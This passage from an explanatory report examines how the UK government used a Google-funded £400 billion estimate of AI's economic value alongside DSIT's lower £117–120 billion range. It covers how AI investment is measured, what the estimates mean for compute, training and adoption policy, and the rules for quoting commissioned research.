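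This is different from the gain that DSIT and BCG estimated. Suppose a software company in Leeds builds an AI system for a supermarket chain and charges £1 million. The software company's output rises as it does the work. The supermarket becomes more productive only if the system helps it waste less food or schedule staff better, perhaps two years later. The £1 million counts towards GDP even if the system never works. Strong growth in programming therefore shows that customers expect AI to be useful, and perhaps that it will be, but doesn't measure whether AI is already useful.

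Some of the growth is also unrelated to AI. Computer programming includes work on payroll systems and ordinary websites. In telecoms, part of the growth reflects falling prices, as the Bennett School (2026) pointed out in June. The price index that statisticians use for the industry has fallen by 21% since 2019. If a phone company's revenue had stayed at £100 million over that period, its measured output would have risen by 27%, because the same money now buys more calls and data.

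Investment in computers has risen too. Spending on plant and machinery reached £22.1 billion in the second quarter, close to the record from early 2022, when firms were taking advantage of tax breaks. The ONS told Reuters that computer hardware contributed, but so did government spending on weapons systems. Hardware purchases also add less to GDP than the amount spent, because the UK imports much of the equipment. If a data centre in Slough buys £10 million of American processors, investment and imports both rise by £10 million, and GDP does not change until the data centre starts using them.

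### How much of the investment is AI?

Business investment grew by 3.7% a year in the two years to mid-2026, up from 0.5% a year in the two years before. In *AI and growth*, the economist Tera Allas (2026) examined whether AI had caused the recovery and found some signs of this in official data, but no confirmation.

She used annual figures up to 2025 that divide investment into 62 industries and ten types of asset, and judged how likely each of the 620 combinations was to involve AI. She classed software, hardware and research at computing and data firms as "probably" AI-related. Software in every other industry is only "possibly" AI-related, since a hospital's new booking system, for example, might or might not use AI. Vehicles are unlikely to be AI-related in any industry. Her results exclude housing and adjust for inflation. The last share in the table is what remains after the other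 two.

| Link to AI | Growth a year, 2022 to 2025 | Share of the total increase in investment |
|---|---|---|
| Probably | 13.7% | 13% |
| Possibly | 6.4% | about 67% |
| Unlikely | 0.6% | about 20% |

AI could therefore account for anywhere from less than 13% to about 80% of the increase. Its share could be below 13% because even the "probably" group includes non-AI computing. That group is growing fast but made up only 2.6% of investment in 2025. Allas thinks it premature to call AI a major driver of the recovery, and the table supports her view. The middle row could change that conclusion because its fastest-growing part, buildings for computing and data services, may include data centres.

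The ONS has tried to measure this kind of spending more directly. City AM reported that investment in digital infrastructure, under a new definition that includes data centres, cables and the software that runs them, rose from £6.3 billion in 2019 to about £11.6 billion in 2024. It was £11.2 billion in 2025, according to The Next Web's *UK digital infrastructure investment hit £11.2bn in 2025*, so investment dipped slightly during the AI boom if the two figures are comparable. The new measure has large gaps, because it leaves out cooling systems and server racks, and the ONS classifies spending under real estate if a property company owns the data centre.

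The trend may soon be easier to see as more data centres are built. The ONS said that 171 projects under way or planned could quadruple data centre investment by 2030.

### What the planned AI account would measure

AI has no category of its own in the national accounts. The UK still calculates GDP under international rules from 2008, which cover software and research but do not mention AI. An update agreed in 2025 adds AI, data and cloud computing.

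In the meantime the ONS plans a thematic account, a separate set of tables that follows the principles of the national accounts but regroups the figures around one subject. Tourism already has one, because tourists' spending is spread across several industries, such as trains, hotels and restaurants. The ONS's *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, last revised in September 2026, reports that statisticians have identified the products they consider relevant to AI but have not yet produced any estimates. They aim to recommend by March 2027 whether a full account is feasible and worthwhile.

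The ONS still has to decide how much production belongs to the UK when, for example, an American company trains a model in Texas, runs it in a data centre near London and bills British customers from Dublin. It also has to value AI that has no market price, which the usual method of valuing output can't do. This includes AI that firms develop for themselves and free software, which is the type of AI that firms in manufacturing, retail and hospitality most often use.

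A finished account should show how much the UK spends on AI and how much AI it produces, which would separate the AI in Allas's "possibly" group from ordinary software. It still could not be used to test DSIT's £117 billion, because most of that would arise in firms that use AI to produce something else. If a solicitor used AI to handle more cases, the account would record the spending on software, but the extra cases would be counted under legal services.

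To measure that gain, researchers need data on individual firms. The ONS has built a dataset that links employers to their employees and hopes to use it to study AI's effects on both. Simply comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't could mislead. In April the Bennett School (2026) found that UK firms using AI spend less on goods and services from other companies. AI may have replaced an advertising agency or an outsourced call centre, in which case part of the firm's higher GVA is the supplier's loss. Or firms that already spent less may have been the first to adopt AI. Researchers would have to follow the same firms from before they adopted AI until well afterwards, and most British firms that use it extensively have probably not done so for long enough.

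## What the lower figure changes for policy and for the use of commissioned research

Researchers will need years of data on individual firms to establish how much AI has added to the economy, but the government began committing money in January 2025. Its main decisions since then have concerned computing power, training and help for firms that want to adopt AI. No published appraisal of these measures relies on the £400 billion figure, and replacing it with £120 billion would change the case for most of them very little.

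When ministers did tie spending to a national estimate, they usually chose a different one. In a written answer in July 2025, the Treasury minister Lord Livermore cited the IMF's estimate of 1.5 percentage points a year and a review of technology adoption. He gave these as the reason the government had committed to fully funding the Action Plan (Parallel Parliament, *Business*, 2025). The IMF's rate implies a gain of roughly £265 billion in 2030, more than twice DSIT's estimate.

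The £400 billion and £120 billion figures are both differences between an economy with AI and one without it. The case for a grant or a course depends on a much smaller difference, between what happens with that measure and without it. If a parcel company buys an AI routing system in 2027 because of a grant, but would have bought one in 2028 anyway, the grant has produced one year of the company's gain. DSIT's scenarios take their adoption rates from the history of older technologies, so the £117 billion in its worked example does not depend on any particular government programme.

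### Computing and data centres

The government accepted the Action Plan's recommendation to expand the UK's "sovereign" AI computing capacity (capacity under national control) at least twentyfold by 2030. It committed £1 billion to the expansion, according to a July 2025 answer by the science minister, Lord Vallance (UK Parliament, 2025).

Peter Kyle gave other reasons for the expansion when he presented the plan. He said researchers needed the machines to develop cutting-edge AI, and that Britain should make the technology as well as use it. His statement did not include the £400 billion. When the House of Lords discussed the statement three days later, none of the peers who questioned Vallance asked about the figure, according to the debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). Ben Spencer asked about it almost 21 months later.

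The peers were more worried about delivery. Lord Markham, a Conservative, complained that the government had promised only to "start to develop the business case process" for a supercomputer, which he expected to take at least a year and a half. A national estimate cannot replace a business case, which compares the costs and benefits of a specific project with the alternatives. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, called the plan "a wish list rather than a plan at present" and asked where the public money would come from.

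To produce as much output as the £1 billion they cost, the new computers would have to account for 0.25% of a single year's gain if that gain is £400 billion, or 0.85% if it is £117 billion. Both shares are small, but the computers might account for none of the gain, because DSIT's figure comes from ordinary firms adopting AI, and a solicitor in Leeds can use a model that runs in Ireland or Virginia.

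The public machines are meant for academics and small companies. Vallance said two of them, Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol, would increase available AI computing power about thirtyfold in 2025. Their value depends mostly on the research they make possible, which DSIT's method leaves out.

The national estimate matters somewhat more for commercial data centres. The government created AI growth zones, where developers get faster planning decisions and better access to power, and sought a private partner for a site that would start at 100 megawatts and could grow to 500. The companies that build data centres take most of the commercial risk, but other users have to compete with them for electricity. Lord Howell, a Conservative, warned that the country had no plans to supply the gigawatts that data centres would need.

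If British firms adopt AI more slowly than the £400 billion estimate assumes, they will need less computing power. That weakens the case for reserving electricity for data centres, although not in proportion, because those in Britain can also train models or serve customers abroad.

### Training for 10 million workers

The training scheme has its own estimate of £7.5 billion a year, which DSIT calculated without using either national figure. On 28 January 2026, after DSIT had begun using its lower national range, ministers raised the scheme's target from 7.5 million workers to 10 million. If the case for training had depended on the size of the national gain, a lower estimate would have been a reason to shrink the scheme.

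Some of the courses take less than 20 minutes, so they use little working time. If 10 million people each took one such course, they would spend about 3.3 million hours on it, worth about £150 million at average output per hour. A worker who later saves 20 minutes has made up that time, however much AI is worth to the country.

DSIT's assumed 1% gain is far more demanding, since it amounts to about 17 hours a year for each person. The decision should depend on whether short courses can achieve anything close to that gain and how much they cost the taxpayer. The UK government's explainer does not give this cost, so readers cannot compare it with the estimated £7.5 billion gain.

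A smaller scheme announced the same day is easier to judge. The government offered £27 million to help employers fill or create up to 1,000 technology jobs, which is £27,000 per job if the scheme reaches 1,000. Officials would assess bids partly on the number and quality of the jobs, according to the technology trade association techUK (2026).

Skills England's claim of a £400 billion skills gap is the part of the training policy that the lower estimate contradicts, because that figure is more than three times what DSIT expects from AI as a whole.

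### The adoption package of June 2026

On 8 June 2026 ministers announced more than £200 million to help firms adopt AI. By then policy had moved "from ambition to adoption", according to techUK's *Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package* (2026). Of the money, £100 million expands Bridge AI, which matches British companies with British AI suppliers. Another £53 million funds other adoption projects, including a wider rollout of a programme that Barnsley pioneered, and each growth zone gets £5 million for local firms and workers.

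The UK government's announcement, *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*, includes neither the £400 billion nor the £120 billion figure. Its only estimate of AI's value to the whole economy is BCG's £1 trillion over ten years, which appears in the notes. But the government had already officially cited the lower figure in support of this policy. Six weeks earlier, in an answer published by UK Parliament, Baroness Lloyd gave DSIT's range as one of the reasons for the government's ambition on AI adoption.

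DSIT's method can be used to estimate how much AI adoption the package must produce to cover its cost. In the medium scenario, 19.2% of firms use AI in 2030 and the gain is £117 billion, so each percentage point of adoption is worth about £6.1 billion a year. One year's extra output would match the £200 million cost if the package persuaded one average-sized firm in 3,000 to adopt AI. In BCG's broad scenario, where the gain per firm is much smaller, it would have to persuade about one in 600.

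Those are low hurdles, but only firms that would not otherwise have adopted AI count towards them. Adoption grows by 25% a year in the medium scenario without the package, and the firms quickest to apply for help are probably those already planning to adopt. If nine in ten recipients would have adopted AI anyway, the scheme has to reach ten times as many firms. The government's announcement does not include an estimate of that share, and the share matters much more to value for money than the choice between £400 billion and £120 billion.

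### Where the difference does matter

The lower figure matters more for policies that impose losses on some people, because there is less national gain to weigh against those losses. One example is the Action Plan's recommendation to change the copyright rules on text and data mining, which determine when AI developers can train models on other people's work without permission. Clement-Jones promised to fight any exemption that required creators to opt out. Baroness Stowell, speaking for the Lords committee on communications and digital policy, welcomed everything in the plan except this recommendation.

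The UK's creative industries produce roughly £125 billion of GVA a year. They look small next to £400 billion, but are about the same size as £120 billion. Neither comparison is a proper appraisal, because weaker copyright would not eliminate the creative industries and stronger copyright would not eliminate the gains from AI. Still, a minister who considered only the £400 billion figure could easily have underestimated what was at stake for the creative industries.

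DSIT's estimate also changes when training would be useful. Markham objected that some of the planned university training would not arrive until autumn 2027, by which time the technology would have moved on. He may be right that the content would be out of date. But in the medium scenario, adoption rises from 12% of firms in 2028 to 47% in 2034, so most of the firms that adopt AI would do so after the training began. If £400 billion were due by 2030, training that began in late 2027 would miss much of the growth.

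### What Google asked for

The 2023 report that contains the £400 billion estimate also contains Google's policy requests. Public First labelled them as Google's suggestions and introduced them as what the country needed to do to take full advantage of AI. This gave Google an interest in a high estimate, because a larger potential gain makes ignoring the requests look more costly. The government later took several steps similar to those Google requested.

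| Google's request in 2023 | Closest government measure | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A National Skills Service that assesses skills, accredits training providers and lets workers build up credits | An online AI Skills Hub, with company courses checked against a Skills England benchmark and a virtual badge | The badge covers basic AI skills and is not part of a general credit system |
| A UK Research Cloud with computing power, AI tools and government datasets for researchers | Dawn, Isambard-AI, the twentyfold expansion and a planned national data library | Google proposed one cloud service run with technology companies |
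| Innovation Impact Assessments for new policies, with advice from an industry panel | A Regulatory Innovation Office, and labs where firms and regulators try out AI together | The AI packages do not require an assessment of every new policy |
| Public research spending consistently above the OECD average by 2030 | Money for computing and AI scholarships | The AI packages contain no such target |

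The first two matches are fairly close, but they are poor evidence that Google caused the policies, because any AI policy for Britain would probably have included skills and computing. Google cited the government's earlier Future of Compute Review in support of its research request. A government online toolkit for digital skills dates from 2020, and techUK says it long urged ministers to build on that toolkit, though Google is a member of techUK. Bellon and colleagues at the IMF identified infrastructure, financing, regulation, skills and trade openness as the conditions for UK gains from AI, and three of those five are also among Google's requests.

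The request for innovation assessments, which would have changed government procedure most, has the weakest match. The 2023 requests do not include the copyright proposal, which caused the most trouble in the Lords and would help companies that train AI models.

### Google as a partner

Google is one of 11 founding partners of the training scheme, along with Microsoft, Amazon, Barclays and others. It provides courses, and Liz Kendall visited a training session at its London headquarters two days before she announced the expansion to 10 million workers, according to the UK government. In June, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI also signed a joint statement with the government, promising to collaborate closely in support of evidence-based policymaking.

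Google paid for the £400 billion estimate, sells the technology, and helps to run the programme that Skills England promoted with the figure. Skills England's October 2025 release names Google as a training partner under a headline about the £400 billion, but does not say that Google commissioned the estimate. That omission is the clearest failure to deal with the conflict of interest, because readers who knew of both roles could have allowed for them.

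The partnership is easier to defend. Companies that make AI tools know how to teach people to use them, and the government checked the selected courses against its own benchmark. But workers may learn one company's products when they need general skills. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the training is Google's, because DSIT withholds the number of completions for each partner as commercially sensitive.

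### The rules for quoting outside research

The Code of Practice for Statistics, which the UK Statistics Authority issues under an Act of Parliament, sets standards of trustworthiness, quality and value for official statistics such as the inflation rate. Neither Public First's £400 billion nor DSIT's range is an official statistic. But under the Ministerial Code, the Prime Minister's rules for ministers, they should be mindful of the statistics code, so it still influences how they use such estimates.

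The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), the authority's regulatory arm, has broader guidance on how government uses numbers in public, which it calls intelligent transparency. When officials or ministers quote a figure, the public should be able to find the source and the data behind it, and the explanation should cover context and limitations. Decisions about publishing analysis should also be free of political influence.

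Under this guidance, a minister who quotes outside research does not have to redo the calculation, but should make clear where the number comes from and how far to trust it. For the £400 billion, one sentence would have been enough: "Public First, in work paid for by Google, estimated in 2023 that generative AI could create over £400 billion in value by 2030, but has not published the full calculation." Clifford's footnote gave the source but not the limitations, and Skills England's press release did not name the original source.

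The public also could not fully check the government's own estimate for the three months before DSIT published its method. The OECD study was available, but DSIT had not explained how it converted the study's growth rates into pounds.

The Aqua Book, the government's guide to producing good analysis, sets out what should happen before a number reaches a minister. The Treasury published it in 2015, after a review prompted by errors in the 2012 competition to run trains on the West Coast Main Line. It says analysis should be repeatable, independent, grounded in reality and objective, with its uncertainty understood and its conclusions robust. Analysis should be checked more thoroughly when more depends on the result.

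By these standards, DSIT's calculation does well on repeatability and less well on uncertainty, while Public First's falls short on both. An official who wanted to use the £400 billion for a decision should have asked Public First for the missing inputs. The government has not said whether anyone did. A light check might have been proportionate for one illustrative sentence in an independent adviser's plan, but Skills England made the figure its headline.

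No published ruling by the OSR or the Statistics Authority on this case can be found. The OSR cannot fine anyone or force a minister to withdraw a claim, so it relies on public letters and statements. In June 2024 it criticised the Conservatives' claim that Labour would raise taxes by £2,000 per household, because people hearing it could not tell that the sum covered four years. The government's £47 billion "each year over a decade" was similarly unclear. A complaint about the £400 billion figure would probably focus on its missing context, since the OSR does not usually decide which economic forecast is right.

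### How serious the failure was

Critics can fairly point out that a minister presented the two figures together only after a year and a question from an opposition MP. But ministers did not hide the new range. Lloyd had given it in an answer published by UK Parliament in November 2025, and Narayan named Google and Public First when Spencer asked.

The complaint about attribution is only partly fair to Clifford, whose footnote pointed to a report that disclosed its funding. It is fairer to the officials who later cited the Action Plan as though it were the source. Skills England's use of the £400 billion figure in 2026 is the hardest to excuse, because a better-documented official estimate was available by then.

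Governments can still use commissioned research. Companies pay for work that nobody else would fund, and when a consultancy publishes its inputs, as BCG did, readers can test the result regardless of who paid for it. The most important check is whether an estimate fits other evidence, including the consultancy's own. In its report for Microsoft, Public First estimated that digital technology had created over £400 billion for the UK economy in the era of the PC. Its estimate for Google implied that generative AI would match that in about seven years. An official who compared the two reports would have had good reason to ask how generative AI could create that much value so quickly.

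The government now has more places to get such advice. In January 2026 it set up a unit on AI and the future of work, with a panel that includes Diane Coyle and the head of the trade union Prospect. In June it appointed Simon Johnson, a Nobel prize-winning economist, to chair a new AI Economics Institute. More than 30 organisations agreed to share information on how they use AI, including Microsoft, Oracle and Salesforce, which also sell AI. Google is not one of them. If the institute relies on companies that sell AI for its evidence, it will face the same problem as Clifford did, unless it publishes enough of that evidence for others to check.
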